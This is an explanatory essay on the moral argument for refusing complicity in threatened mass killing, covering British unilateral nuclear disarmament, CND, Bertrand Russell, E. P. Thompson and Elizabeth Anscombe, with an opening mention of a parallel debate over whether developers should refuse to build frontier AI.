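# Refusing complicity in mass killing as a reason for unilateral disarmament, and for not building frontier AI

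## Nuclear deterrence and the argument for refusing to take part in it

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing attack by threatening nuclear retaliation. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and deterrence is the usual reason their governments give for keeping them. Some opponents reply that a nation must not take part in a threat to kill whole populations, and so should give up its own weapons even if its rivals keep theirs. Critics say this keeps the refusing nation innocent while other people bear the risk. There is a similar dispute over frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Some people who fear that such systems could kill on a vast scale think a developer should refuse to build them, whatever its competitors do. Others think refusing would only leave the work to less careful developers.

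Much of the nuclear dispute concerns British weapons, because Britain's arsenal is small and a mass movement has more than once pressed the country to disarm alone.

### What deterrence threatens, and who must carry it out

In *Polanski's nuclear misfire*, Wheatcroft sets out the reasoning behind deterrence: if two sides can each inflict terrible damage, and the side that strikes first cannot escape retaliation, neither will strike. A deterring state directs its threat at a government, because governments decide whether to attack. But most of the people killed in the retaliation would be city residents outside that government, many of whom had no say in what it did. States keep their target lists secret and tend to describe the targets as military bases or centres of state power, but a warhead that hits a ministry in a capital also kills the people who live around it.

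The threat deters only if the other side believes that someone would carry it out, and the British system is designed to secure that belief. Britain has about 225 warheads and Russia has 5,459, according to Federation of American Scientists figures for 2025 cited in Večernji list's *Velikoj Britaniji se trese tlo pod nogama u NATO-u*. Britain has kept at least one nuclear-armed submarine at sea at all times since 1969. Each of its four Vanguard-class submarines can carry up to 16 Trident missiles and 48 warheads, according to Il Post's *Quattro lettere su cosa fare in caso di attacco nucleare* (2026). An enemy who cannot find the submarine at sea cannot destroy it in a first strike, so it could still retaliate after Britain had been destroyed.

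Every new British prime minister, most recently Andy Burnham in July 2026, has to decide in advance how submarine commanders should respond to a nuclear attack, and write four identical "letters of last resort" by hand, one for the safe of each submarine. A commander opens the letter only if a nuclear attack has killed both the prime minister and the person who takes nuclear decisions in the prime minister's place. According to Portal Obronny's *Nowy premier Zjednoczonego Królestwa i listy ostateczne*, a commander may first check, among other things, whether BBC Radio 4 is still on the air. No prime minister's letter has become public. Scholars whom Il Post cites think there are four main options: order retaliation, forbid it, tell the commander to take instructions from an ally such as the United States, or leave the decision to the commander.

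By the time anyone reads such a letter, deterrence has failed. Retaliation would then kill a great many people in the attacking country and save few, if any, in Britain. A prime minister might privately decide against it, and nobody would find out, because officials destroy each letter unopened when its author leaves office. The crew, however, train to launch on a valid order, and an adversary fears the submarine because it has reason to think they would obey.

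### Unilateral disarmament in Britain

Unilateral disarmament means giving up one's own nuclear weapons without waiting for others to do the same. Walter (1962), in *Damned Fools in Utopia*, wrote that unilateralists hoped to lighten the balance of terror by having one side move after the other, while multilateralists, who favour negotiated disarmament, hoped to do it by having both sides move at once. A unilateralist may want every state to disarm, and may expect the first to influence the rest, but does not make the first move depend on the others.

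Politicians often do not distinguish negotiated disarmament from unilateral disarmament. In January 2026 Zack Polanski, leader of the Green Party of England and Wales, called for negotiated disarmament through talks that would "look at everyone denuclearising" (quoted in Nation.Cymru, *Green Party is ‘high on drugs, soft on Putin’, Prime Minister says*, 2026). In the same month he called for unilateral disarmament, writing that "we need to ditch Trident – and fast" (Polanski, *Trump’s threat to Greenland must be a wake-up call for Britain*, 2026).

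A pacifist rejects all war, whereas a unilateralist may want a strong army and navy and even a military alliance. Eaton (2026), in *The Greens’ defence problem*, reports that the Scottish National Party says an independent Scotland would be a "non-nuclear member" of Nato, with Denmark and Norway as its models. Leaving Nato is thus a separate question from giving up nuclear weapons. Green policy has also separated the two. Kenyon (2026), in *Will Nato split the Green Party?*, recounts how members voted in 2023 to reform the alliance from within. Nato membership is still awkward for anyone who objects to nuclear threats on principle, since even a non-nuclear member relies on American nuclear weapons for protection.

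The British movement took shape in the winter of 1957–58. Britain had tested a thermonuclear bomb at Christmas Island in May 1957. Aneurin Bevan, the dominant figure on the Labour left, had been a critic of British nuclear weapons, but on 3 October he told his party's conference that renouncing them would send a British Foreign Secretary "naked into the conference chamber". On 2 November the *New Statesman* published "Britain and the Nuclear Bombs", in which the writer J. B. Priestley made a moral, financial and political case for giving the weapons up. The philosopher Bertrand Russell backed him the following week in a letter to the editor, "Britain and the H-bomb" (Russell, 1957). So many readers wrote in support that the magazine's editor, Kingsley Martin, called a meeting in December to consider a national campaign.

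The Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament (CND) launched on 17 February 1958 at Central Hall, Westminster, with Russell as president and Canon John Collins as chairman. According to *Tremble, Dammit!* (Greer, 1963), a hostile but detailed history, CND's specific aim was unilateral nuclear disarmament for Great Britain. That Easter a smaller group, the Direct Action Committee, organised the first march from London to the weapons research plant at Aldermaston. The Committee also appealed to people who worked on the weapons. In 1959 its members picketed missile sites and a bomb depot at Sutton Heath and pleaded with building workers to stop. By the Committee's own count, two of the workers left their jobs.

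In October 1960 Labour's conference at Scarborough narrowly adopted a unilateralist policy, but the party leader, Hugh Gaitskell, got it overturned a year later. Russell had lost patience with CND's methods, and on 24 October 1960 he resigned as its president to lead, with the Reverend Michael Scott, the Committee of 100, a group willing to use non-violent civil disobedience. McMaster University's *Fused, Fizzing, and Ready to Go Off* follows the Committee through the mass sit-downs of 1961, for which Russell, at 89, served seven days in prison. The movement faded after a court jailed its main organisers in February 1962.

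The British movement for unilateral nuclear disarmament revived in 1980. Nato had decided the previous December to station American cruise missiles in western Europe, and the Conservative government chose the Trident missile in July. The historian E. P. Thompson published the pamphlet *Protest and Survive*, and Bruce Kent, a Catholic priest, became general secretary of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament. Labour fought the elections of 1983 and 1987 on a promise to remove nuclear weapons from Britain, then dropped unilateralism in 1989.

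In late 2026 a Labour government is renewing the whole system. It has promised to build four Dreadnought-class submarines, the first to enter service in the early 2030s, to maintain the current deterrent until then, and to pay for upgrades that include a new warhead. Ministers call these promises the "nuclear triple lock" in their announcement *Major £8.4bn investment advances UK nuclear deterrent and backs British industry*. *Britain’s £50bn nuclear reckoning* (Case, 2026) reports that nuclear forces will take 20 to 25 per cent of the defence budget over the coming years, and that Britain relies on the United States for equipment and know-how. On 26 November the government added an £8 billion contract for submarine maintenance and naval bases, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Major £8 billion investment to upgrade UK nuclear submarine availability* (2026). The Greens remain the best-known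 party opponents of the weapons in England, but their position has become less clear. *‘High on drugs and soft on Putin’* (Rentoul) points out that their 2024 manifesto made no explicit pledge to give the weapons up, while Polanski, the party's leader, wants Britain to disarm and persuade others to follow. In November 2026 he welcomed a report from Verdant, a think tank close to the party. The World Socialist Web Site's *Green Party leader Zack Polanski bows to big business and British imperialism* (2026), an attack from the far left, describes the report as backing both Nato membership and nuclear weapons. Polanski denied endorsing its conclusions and said he had backed "a proper conversation about national security". CND (2026) scheduled the relaunch of Green CND, its group within the party, for 1 December.

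### The refusal argument in five steps

The refusal argument is one of many arguments against nuclear weapons. It holds that keeping them makes a nation and its citizens parties to threatened mass killing. Its supporters have stated it in various ways, and the five steps below are this report's own reconstruction.

1. Deliberately killing the people of cities is wrong, whatever it prevents.
2. The deterrent works only if someone is prepared to do it.
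3. Being prepared to do it is itself wrong.
4. Those who order, build, pay for or approve the deterrent share in the wrong.
5. A rival's doing the same gives no permission.

The conclusion is that the nation, and everyone with a part in its deterrent, must stop now, whatever others do.

The ban on killing the people of cities is a moral constraint, meaning that it forbids an act even when the act would have better results. Suppose a teacher could quieten a disorderly class by punishing a pupil she knows is innocent. Most people think this would be wrong, even if every other child would learn more that afternoon. Consequentialism is the view that only an act's outcomes make it right or wrong. A consequentialist would ask the teacher to weigh the quiet classroom against the harm to the pupil and the damage to the children's trust in her, and to punish him if the overall outcome would be better.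 A consequentialist would judge deterrence the same way, by comparing how many people the threat is likely to save with how many it is likely to kill.

Some people treat the constraint against killing the innocent as absolute, while others think it gives way when the harm at stake is large enough. The refusal argument includes the words "whatever it prevents", so it relies on an absolute constraint. Without those words, its supporters would have to show that the wars and conquests deterrence may prevent are not harmful enough to override the constraint, and their case would depend on the kind of forecast they hoped to avoid.

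The ban is also limited to killing city populations, so a person can accept it and still approve of conventional war, or even of using a nuclear weapon against warships far out at sea. Defenders of deterrence sometimes rely on this limit to argue that civilian deaths would be a side effect of striking military targets. Opponents answer that the prospect of those deaths is a large part of what frightens the adversary.

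The claim that the deterrent needs someone prepared to kill describes how the system works in practice. In principle, a bluff could also deter if everyone in the chain of command had secretly resolved never to fire and the adversary never suspected it. It is hard to see how a state could keep up such a bluff for more than half a century as crews changed. If only the prime minister were bluffing, he or she would still be relying on officers who were prepared to fire.

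Many people who accept the argument up to this point reject its third step. They agree that destroying a city would be monstrous, but think it right to be ready to do it because the readiness makes that destruction less likely. This readiness is a conditional intention, an intention to do something if a stated event happens. The dispute is over whether such an intention can be wrong when its purpose is to prevent the event. Philosophers such as Elizabeth Anscombe, Germain Grisez and John Finnis developed the strictest case that it can.

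Complicity means sharing responsibility for a wrong that others commit, by contributing to it or joining in it. Someone who lends a friend a van, knowing that he wants it for a burglary, is complicit even if he never enters the house. Many people besides the officer who would fire might be complicit in the British deterrent in this way. According to the government's announcement of the Dreadnought funding, the nuclear programme involves around 47,000 jobs and more than 6,000 suppliers, and there are also the taxpayers and voters. They obviously do not all share responsibility equally. A prime minister who writes an order to retaliate has chosen something that a welder in Barrow has not, and a taxpayer has little chance to opt out. The fourth step is only that each has some share. The Direct Action Committee made roughly this argument to the building workers in 1959.

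A person can also refuse out of integrity, which is easy to confuse with the wish to avoid complicity. Integrity, in the philosopher Bernard Williams's sense, is the tie between a person's actions and the commitments they live by. A lifelong campaigner against drink acts from integrity if she turns down a job writing advertisements for a brewery because it would go against the commitment she has built her life around. She need not think that brewing is a crime, or that she would share the blame for anyone's drinking. The refusal argument set out above depends on complicity and does not need integrity, though many refusers have clearly been moved by both.

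The last step answers the complaint that the other side does it too. A shopkeeper whose competitors all short-change their customers still owes his own customers the correct change, even if honesty puts him at a disadvantage. A supporter of the refusal argument can admit that a rival's arsenal makes disarmament dangerous, perhaps very dangerous, but denies that the danger makes a forbidden act permissible. This reply is only as strong as the absolute ban in the first step, since anyone who thinks enough pressure can override the ban will count a nuclear-armed rival as pressure.

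### How refusal differs from the claim that disarming is safer

Most public arguments for British disarmament have instead been that the country, or the world, would be safer or better off without the weapons. The Green manifesto of 2024 observed that most countries have no weapons of mass destruction "and are safer as a result". Polanski argued in January 2026 that it was foolish to pay billions for a system that cannot operate without American support. In June 2026 CND complained about waste, pointing out that the nine nuclear states had spent a record $119 billion on their arsenals in 2025 and that Britain was now spending more than Russia (Labour Outlook, *Britain has become third largest nuclear weapons spender*, 2026). Russell wrote in 1957 mainly about human survival and the spread of the bomb to more states. He did tell Martin in private that he did not like his country to be among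 those that "add to this infamy", which sounds much more like refusing complicity, but he was referring to the cancers and deformities that test explosions cause.

Evidence about security or cost can weaken practical arguments for disarmament without weakening the argument for refusing to take part in mass killing. Wheatcroft objects to Polanski that Britain should not disarm while Russia is at war in Ukraine and American protection is in doubt. If she is right about the danger, the safety argument for disarming is much weaker, but the refusal argument is unaffected because it doesn't depend on disarmament being safe. Similarly, if Trident became cheap, reliable and wholly British, Polanski's January argument would no longer apply, but someone who believes in refusal would object to the new system as much as to the old one.

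The two arguments also have different implications for individuals. Whoever sets defence policy must judge whether disarmament would make Britain safer, and a citizen who thinks it would can campaign for it while still working at the shipyard. Someone who accepts all five steps has to leave the shipyard, whether or not the government changes its mind. They must also be willing to say that Britain should disarm even if that makes an attack on it more likely, as few politicians who favour disarmament have been.

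## What Bertrand Russell and E. P. Thompson argued

Bertrand Russell and E. P. Thompson were the best-known writers in the British movement for unilateral nuclear disarmament, Russell around 1960 and Thompson in the 1980s. Each sometimes argued from complicity, saying that people who go along with a government that prepares to kill whole populations share in its guilt. Much more often they argued from survival. That argument, unlike the one from complicity, depends on a forecast that nuclear weapons would probably end up killing the people who relied on them for protection.

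### Russell's threat of war, 1945–48

Between 1945 and 1948, while only the United States had atomic bombs, Russell proposed that Western governments threaten the Soviet Union with nuclear war unless it accepted international control of atomic energy and, in some versions, joined a world government. He thought two rival states with atomic bombs would eventually fight, and that only an international authority with a monopoly on the weapons could stop them.

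Some of his critics have taken this as a call to attack Russia without warning. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, replies that they confuse three positions: wanting the West to attack at once, wanting it to issue an ultimatum and expecting the Soviet Union to give way, and wanting the same ultimatum but expecting a refusal. Perkins finds that from 1945 to 1947 Russell publicly favoured an ultimatum and expected it to succeed. In September 1945 Russell told a friend that he "should not dream of advocating" an American war to build a world empire. In a private letter to Walter Marseille in May 1948, he wrote that he did not think the Russians would "yield without war", but he still endorsed the ultimatum.

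Lackey (1984), in *Russell's contribution to the study of nuclear weapons policy*, reconstructs Russell's thoroughly consequentialist reasoning. Russell thought that if the Soviet Union got the bomb, a war with atomic weapons on both sides was likely, and that a short war with them on only one side would kill far fewer people. If those were the only choices, he reasoned, the West should risk the short war while it could. This argument depends on its facts, and Lackey shows that some of Russell's were wrong. The United States had two atomic bombs in 1945, thirteen in 1947 and no more than fifty in 1948, and in a practice night raid on Dayton, Ohio, in 1948, none of its bombers completed the mission as planned. A war would have killed a great many Russians and probably still left the Red Army in control of western Europe. Russell could not have known the size of the stockpile because it was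 a closely kept secret, but Lackey thinks he should have allowed for not knowing it.

Lackey also thinks Russell's ultimatum differed little in practice from a plain call for war, because it demanded that the Soviet Union give up its sovereignty. Perkins objects that Russell would have taken away only the right to arm and make war, and would have let the Russians keep their socialism. Perkins seems right about what Russell asked for, but Stalin may not have seen the distinction.

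On either reading, Russell was recommending what the refusal argument forbids. The ultimatum required a real willingness to bomb Soviet cities, and he admitted this in a television interview in March 1959, saying, "you can't threaten unless you're prepared to have your bluff called". He had by then been president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament for a year, and he said he did not repent of the policy.

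### Russell's argument from survival

The Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb in 1949, and both sides had hydrogen bombs a few years later. Russell now believed that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the reasoning that had once supported making a threat became a reason against it. In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) argued mainly that such a war was likely to start by accident. Each side kept bombers ready to leave within minutes, because a surprise attack might destroy any that stayed on the ground. He wrote that American radar operators had several times mistaken geese, and at least once the moon, for a Soviet attack, and that the bombers had set off before anyone discovered the error. He thought a fatal mistake was improbable in any one month, but called it "almost a certainty" over a long cold war.

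If the chance of an accidental war is *p* in any month, the chance of getting through *n* months without one is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. If the monthly chance were 1 per cent, to take an illustrative figure, the chance of avoiding such a war would be about 30 per cent over ten years (0.99<sup>120</sup>) and under 3 per cent over thirty.

This argument works only if the monthly chance does not fall much. Suppose governments keep making their systems safer, so that the chance of an accident is 10 per cent in the first year and halves every year after. The total chance then stays below 20 per cent, however long the cold war lasts. Russell allowed for this by writing that war would become almost certain "unless policies are changed", and to some extent they did change. By the late 1960s, as Lackey points out, both sides had weapons that could survive a first strike, which made it less urgent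 to fire at the first alarm. Lackey thinks the greatest weakness of Russell's earlier book *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare* (1959) is that Russell did not analyse such a system, even though the first nuclear submarines were already under construction.

Russell also quoted the novelist C. P. Snow, who had said it was certain that some of the bombs would go off within ten years. There was no nuclear attack in those ten years, or in the fifty-five that followed. This is strong evidence against a risk as high as 1 per cent a month, but much weaker evidence against a small risk, which would also make war nearly certain eventually if it never shrank.

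Many of Russell's readers feared Soviet rule more than war, and some quoted the American revolutionary Patrick Henry: "Give me Liberty, or give me Death". Russell asked them to suppose that communism was as bad as its worst enemies claimed. Later generations could still improve it, as people have reformed or overthrown other tyrannies, but nobody could improve a world of corpses. He applied the same reasoning to a Stalinist who dreaded a capitalist victory. In October 1945, in an article that Lackey quotes, he had preferred "all the chaos of war conducted by means of atomic bombs" to world domination by a government like the Nazis'. By 1961 he was comparing tyranny with the possible end of the species. This matters a great deal to the argument, because if many people survived a nuclear war, they might rebuild too. Russell admitted he did not know how many would survive, but he expected even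 a lucky outcome to leave them under harsh dictatorships that rationed everything.

In *Common Sense and Nuclear Warfare*, Russell explained why two governments might fail to back down even though both saw the danger. He compared them to two youths who drive straight at each other until one swerves and the other jeers "Chicken!" Lackey, who could find no earlier use of the comparison in the writing on nuclear strategy, sets it out as a game. Each driver most prefers to hold firm while the other swerves, then that both swerve, then that he alone swerves, and least of all a crash. A driver who thinks his opponent is sensible will expect him to swerve, and so has a reason to hold firm. Pointing out the common danger is therefore not enough to stop the game. But because swerving alone is better than a crash, a driver who is sure that the other will never swerve ought to swerve himself. This provides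 a case for unilateral disarmament that appeals only to self-interest.

Russell thought nuclear weapons were immoral, but he gave this surprisingly little emphasis. In *Has Man a Future?* he remarked that bows and arrows are immoral too, though he granted that nuclear weapons are far worse in degree, since killing two hundred million people is two hundred million times as bad as killing one. He thought the weapons were new in making it certain that both sides would lose. Someone who believed in an absolute ban on killing the innocent would not have reasoned this way. Russell judged how wrong killing was by the number of dead, so he could not rule out in principle a threat that saved more lives than it took.

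Russell came closer to a moral constraint when he wrote about neutral countries. He argued that whatever right a nation has to defend its own form of government, it has no right to kill millions of people in India or Africa who only want to be left alone. He made no exception for cases where enough was at stake. The same argument could apply to a family in Moscow that had no say in Soviet policy, but Russell based it on the neutrals' wish to stay out of the quarrel and did not extend it to Soviet civilians.

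### What Russell said about complicity

Russell made his harshest statement about complicity on 26 January 1963, three months after the Cuban missile crisis, in a few paragraphs he sent to the Israeli newspaper *Maariv*. The full text first appeared in *Russell on Nuclear Deterrence* (Perkins and Russell, 2004). He wrote that nuclear policy "is based on the willingness to commit genocide". He argued that anyone who accepts it, or lets it continue "without personal protest", is taking the role of Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised the deportation of Jews to the death camps and whom Israel had hanged the year before.

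This is close to the refusal argument. Russell condemned governments for acts they were willing to commit but had not yet committed, and he extended the guilt to their citizens. He blamed East and West alike and did not treat either side's weapons as an excuse for the other's. But he asked less of people than the refusal argument does. A welder who builds missile submarines all week and marches against them on Saturday has made a personal protest, so by the letter's wording he would no longer be an Eichmann. Russell also appealed to outcomes at one point, calling national policies "worse in consequence" than Hitler's.

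The comparison with Eichmann is hard to defend as it stands. Unlike Eichmann, a citizen who fails to protest has organised no killing, and the killing his government threatens may never happen. Russell's account of how such crimes become possible is more convincing. He argued that people feel helpless to stop something barbarous, gradually put up with it and end by justifying it. These words may not be Russell's own, however. Lackey warns that in Russell's last period, which he dates from the Cuban crisis, it is difficult to tell which essays Russell wrote and which his secretary, Ralph Schoenman, and others drafted for him.

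But Russell had spoken in the same way before the Cuban missile crisis. In a 1961 speech at Birmingham, which he recalled in the third volume of his *Autobiography*, he said that people could not obey "murderers". If an order really is to help with murder, a person ought to refuse it whether or not refusing does any good, so the remark fits the argument from complicity better than an argument that rests on a forecast.

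The Committee of 100, the civil disobedience group that Russell led, held its first sit-down in London in February 1961 to protest against an agreement to base American submarines with Polaris nuclear missiles in Britain. In a declaration for the sit-down, John, Scott and colleagues (1961) demanded that Britain reject nuclear weapons and every alliance that depends on them. The four signatories were the painter Augustus John, the Reverend Michael Scott, Russell and the critic Herbert Read. They said they could "no longer stand aside", and called on scientists to refuse to work on the weapons and on workers to "black" (boycott) such work.

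A worker who followed this advice would have stopped helping to make the weapons. But the signatories also had a different aim, which was to stop production through direct action. If three welders in a yard of thousands had walked out, they would have ended their own complicity but done almost nothing to stop production.

Russell's judgement of scientists also depended on circumstances. In *Has Man a Future?* he blamed scientists who helped their governments build nuclear weapons, but excused the physicists who built the first atomic bomb, because they had good reason to fear that Hitler would get one before them. He thought the hydrogen bomb was different because the United States decided to build it in peacetime, when the Soviet Union was certain to have one at about the same time, and because it could not bring victory to either side. So Russell believed that a rival's weapons programme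 could justify building an atomic bomb, at least when the rival was Hitler and the bomb might decide the war. Someone who holds that a rival's conduct never justifies building such a weapon cannot make that exception.

The sit-downs were not refusals to take part in killing, as Russell made clear. In *Civil disobedience*, the day before the first one, Russell (1961) distinguished two reasons for breaking the law. A person may refuse to do something wicked that the law commands, as a conscientious objector does when he refuses to fight. Or a person may break the law to change a law or a policy, and Russell called this kind of disobedience "a means of propaganda". He said that his own protest was propaganda. Newspapers had got used to CND's marches, so campaigners had to do something that "the press is sure to report". He also hoped that if everyone who disapproved of the government's policy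 joined in, they could make it impossible to carry out.

An airman who refuses to load a bomb has kept out of the killing, even if his refusal gets no publicity and another airman loads the bomb instead. A protester who sits down in Whitehall was not taking part in the killing in any way that sitting down could end, and by Russell's own standard he achieves very little without publicity. Russell's prison sentence later in 1961 is therefore weaker evidence for the refusal argument than it might seem, because he was jailed for trying to change a policy.

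In the same article, Russell did give what he considered an example of refusal. Claude Eatherly, an American airman, had taken part in the bombing of Hiroshima and later broke the law repeatedly in protest against nuclear weapons. Russell thought the case showed that often "only by breaking the law can a man escape from committing atrocious crimes". The case is weak support for this, because nobody had told Eatherly what the bomb would do, and he broke the law only afterwards, to draw attention to the weapons and to relieve his guilt. The passage does contain moral criticism of Hiroshima, which Lackey could not find anywhere in Russell's work.

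### Thompson's *Protest and Survive*

Thompson was a socialist historian who had fought in Italy in the Second World War. He wrote *Protest and Survive* (1980) in reply to a letter in *The Times* from Michael Howard, the professor of the history of war at Oxford. Howard had written that the American cruise missiles due to arrive in Britain would make it a likely target for limited Soviet strikes. He wanted a serious civil defence programme because he thought Britain's nuclear threats would look like a bluff without one. Thompson adapted his title from a government booklet, *Protect and Survive*, which advised households to shelter at home behind old doors, sandbags and heavy furniture.

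Thompson began with what a "limited" strike would do. Planners rate a missile's accuracy by the radius within which half the shots should land. The other half are expected to land outside it, and Upper Heyford, one of the likely bases, is less than fifteen miles from the centre of Oxford. Two Conservative MPs had calculated that civil defence might reduce British deaths in a nuclear war from about thirty-five million to twenty million. As he read Howard, the purpose of saving those fifteen million people was to keep the survivors calm enough for the government to go on to the next stage of the war.

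Thompson's main argument, like Russell's, was about what would happen over time. He granted that deterrence might have prevented a major war in Europe for thirty years, but called it "a degenerative state". Two hundred weapons would have been enough to destroy the world's major cities, and there were now about 50,000. The arms industries and security services had grown powerful on both sides. Governments needed secrecy, and frightening stories about the enemy, to justify the expense. Strategists who had once said that nobody could win a nuclear war were planning small ones they thought they might win. He concluded that a general nuclear war was already probable and becoming more so.

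Russell had imagined a fairly steady risk of nuclear war that adds up over the years. Thompson thought the risk was growing, because deterrence was changing the societies that practised it. His version explains more, but it is also easier to test, and events went against it. He wrote that the general direction was always towards nuclear war, and within about ten years the cold war had ended without one. Peace campaigners have claimed some of the credit, but others dispute this.

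Thompson spent very little of the pamphlet on the argument from refusal. He asked whether a nuclear war would be better than defeat, and whether his readers were prepared to endorse using the weapons against the children and old people of an enemy country. He answered "no" to both, joked that such moral questions would be improper in an academic discussion, and moved on. His question was about using the weapons, and many supporters of deterrence would also answer no, because they hope the threat will make using them unnecessary. Thompson noticed this, and thought their confidence in deterrence had let them avoid the question. He did not argue that the threat is wrong even if it works.

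Thompson thought that wars begin in language and culture, when people preparing for war learn to call others "the enemy" and to describe their deaths in technical terms, long before anyone fires a missile. Howard had called the results of a nuclear attack "disagreeable consequences", and strategists called the destruction of Russian cities "unacceptable damage". Thompson believed that such phrases keep people from imagining what they are planning, and so make them more willing to do it. He pointed out that Western leaders had found it quite thinkable to bomb two Japanese cities when the alternative was to lose some thousands more of their own soldiers.

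On this view a person can do wrong long before a war starts. Thompson accused Howard of preparing people's minds for extermination, and added that it was "no defence" that Soviet ideologists were doing much the same. This was the closest he came in the pamphlet to saying that a rival's conduct does not permit one's own side to do the same. He asked other academics only to examine how their culture had gone wrong and to "demur" in public. He also said that he did not suppose himself a more moral person than Howard.

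Even here Thompson was partly making a forecast, since he believed that a corrupted culture leads to nuclear war. Without that belief he could still have objected to Howard, because it is wrong to talk of twenty million deaths as if they were an inconvenience, but he would have had much less reason to tell his readers that they must protest at once.

### Exterminism and the critics on the left

In *Notes on Exterminism, the Last Stage of Civilization*, Thompson (1980) made a more theoretical case to fellow Marxists. Marx had written that the hand-mill gives us a society with feudal lords and the steam-mill a society with industrial capitalists. Thompson asked what kind of society we get from factories that make nuclear weapons. His answer was "exterminism", by which he meant the features of a society's economy, politics and ideology that push it towards the extermination of multitudes, even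 if nobody intends it.

The United States and the Soviet Union had 6,500 substantial nuclear weapons between them in 1960 and 14,200 in 1979. Thompson attributed this growth to a kind of momentum. Laboratories were already working on the weapons of the year 2000, the armed services competed for money, and each bloc answered the other's improvements. He did not think military need could explain the growth, since each side had been able to destroy the other for some twenty years. He also thought the weapons restricted what politicians could do. Missiles could travel from one continent to the other in about ten minutes, so in a crisis a few military technicians might have to decide how to respond before they could reach the president.

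This theory fits poorly with the charge of complicity, which requires someone prepared to kill. Thompson thought war might come through accident or panic, without anyone having willed it, so there need not be any "murderers" to disobey. But he also observed that the weapons depend on many scientists, academics and civil servants who accept the system's rules. A reader could reasonably conclude that those people should stop, as the Committee of 100 had told scientists to do twenty years earlier.

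Some Marxists thought that campaigning against the bomb was a distraction. By Thompson's account, which he admitted was a caricature, they held that Western imperialism caused the arms race, Soviet weapons were defensive, and CND had failed because it gave in to "moralism and pacifism". He replied that there were two imperial powers, and that the Soviet Union had been steadily building up its nuclear forces since the mid-1960s without a profit motive. He also argued that the charge of moralism applied to the Marxists themselves, because calling Soviet missiles defensive credits the Soviet leaders with good intentions, when what matters is that both sides have armed themselves for an instant and annihilating attack.

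Raymond Williams, the Welsh socialist critic and novelist, supported disarmament, but he thought the idea of exterminism came close to technological determinism, as if the weapons had developed without anyone choosing to build them. He also wanted campaigners to join their refusal to a practical programme, because despair would not hold a movement together. Thompson had partly answered the first objection in his essay. He wrote that the arsenals did not grow independently of political decisions, and his point was that decisions about weapons limit what politicians can decide later. In *Protest and Survive* he had also said that he was reluctant to think the drift towards war was fully determined.

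Chris Harman, of the Socialist Workers Party, saw the Soviet Union as a form of state-run capitalism. He held that competition between capitalist states drove the arms race and that only organised workers could end it. Thompson agreed that arms manufacturers' profits made the race worse, but he thought bureaucracy and ideology would be enough to drive it without them, since in both blocs the state is the customer and officials start the research. He had also written in *Protest and Survive* that he was a socialist but had not based his argument on socialism, because the danger threatened everyone.

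Williams and Harman disagreed with Thompson about what caused the arms race and who could stop it, rather than about refusal itself. Someone who thinks it wrong in itself to take part in threatened mass killing would have to refuse no matter which of them was right.

### How far each man meant "whatever others do"

Russell wanted Britain to give up its weapons and leave Nato without waiting for the Soviet Union. In *Has Man a Future?*, he argued that a neutral Britain could do more for peace, and that some of its people would be more likely to survive a war. He added that leading American experts did not think the West would be seriously weaker without Britain.

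Russell did not ask the United States or the Soviet Union to disarm unilaterally. He wanted them to begin with a joint declaration that nuclear war would be a disaster for everyone, followed by a two-year truce on provocative acts. During the truce, a small committee would work out proposals, perhaps with four members from each bloc and four from neutral countries. Its first principle would be that the proposals as a whole gave neither side a net gain. If Russell had thought it wrong to keep nuclear weapons whatever other countries did, he would have had to tell Washington and Moscow to disarm at once, without waiting for each other. Only his letter to *Maariv* and a few speeches suggest that he ever thought this, and in them he told people to protest and disobey but did not say what a government should do if its rival stayed armed.

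Thompson's demands were more absolute. He wrote in *Protest and Survive* that each country's peace movement should oppose its own state's use of nuclear weapons absolutely, and should demand disarmament without any thought of bargaining. Britain should get rid of Polaris, by then its own submarine missile, and have nothing to do with Nato's nuclear plans. Campaigners should ignore complaints that this helped the other side. But he expected the other side to respond eventually. He wanted movements in both blocs, and an end to nuclear weapons everywhere from Poland to Portugal. He believed success in the West would relax the tension that Soviet leaders used to justify repression, which would give protesters in the East more room to act. So he refused to bargain partly because he thought refusing was the best way to get both sides to disarm.

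Thompson (1986) was more generous to his opponents a few years later in *From protest to survival*, the first Bertrand Russell Peace Lectures at McMaster University in Canada. He called Russell "an absolutist" and said that absolutism had "not yet worked". "Absolutist" is misleading if it suggests a man with unbreakable moral rules, since Russell had been ready to bomb Soviet cities in 1948. Thompson also called him an abolitionist, and seems to have had in mind the scale of Russell's demands for an end to nuclear weapons and to war.

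In the same lecture Thompson set out the best case he could for deterrence. States have always fought wars, and history gives no sign that they are about to stop, so perhaps only the fear of annihilation can restrain them. He thought there were good replies to this, and he believed public opinion was a large part of the reason nobody had used the bomb since 1945. He also expected a nuclear war within thirty years, a period that ended in 2016, unless something dramatic changed. But he told his audience not to treat deterrence as "only a bad moral smell", and said that people "who profoundly desire peace can honestly hold" the argument for it. If he was right about that, it is very hard to see how accepting nuclear policy could put someone in the same moral position as Eichmann.

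If someone had proved to both men that deterrence would keep the peace permanently and that disarming would cause a war, Russell would probably have accepted the weapons, as he had accepted the atomic threat when he thought it would work. Thompson would still have hated a culture that plans for mass killing, but he would have had few arguments against an honest supporter of deterrence. Anyone who thinks Britain should disarm even then has to show that the threat is wrong in itself, as Elizabeth Anscombe and the philosophers who followed her tried to do.

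## The strict argument that threatening mass killing is itself wrong

The philosophers who made the strictest case against nuclear deterrence started from the premise that murder is wrong, rather than from the risk of war. They tried to show that being prepared to commit murder is also wrong, even when deterrence works and nobody dies.

### Murder and the bombing of cities

In 1956 the University of Oxford decided to give an honorary degree to Harry Truman, who as American president had ordered the atomic bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Elizabeth Anscombe, a Catholic philosopher who taught there, opposed it and explained why in a pamphlet, *Mr Truman's Degree*. She argued that choosing to kill innocent people as a means to an end is always murder, and that Truman had done this to make Japan surrender. She did not think that saving lives could justify murder, even if, as many people thought,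 the bombs had saved lives by making an invasion unnecessary. She also thought an invasion had seemed necessary only because the Allies insisted on unconditional surrender.

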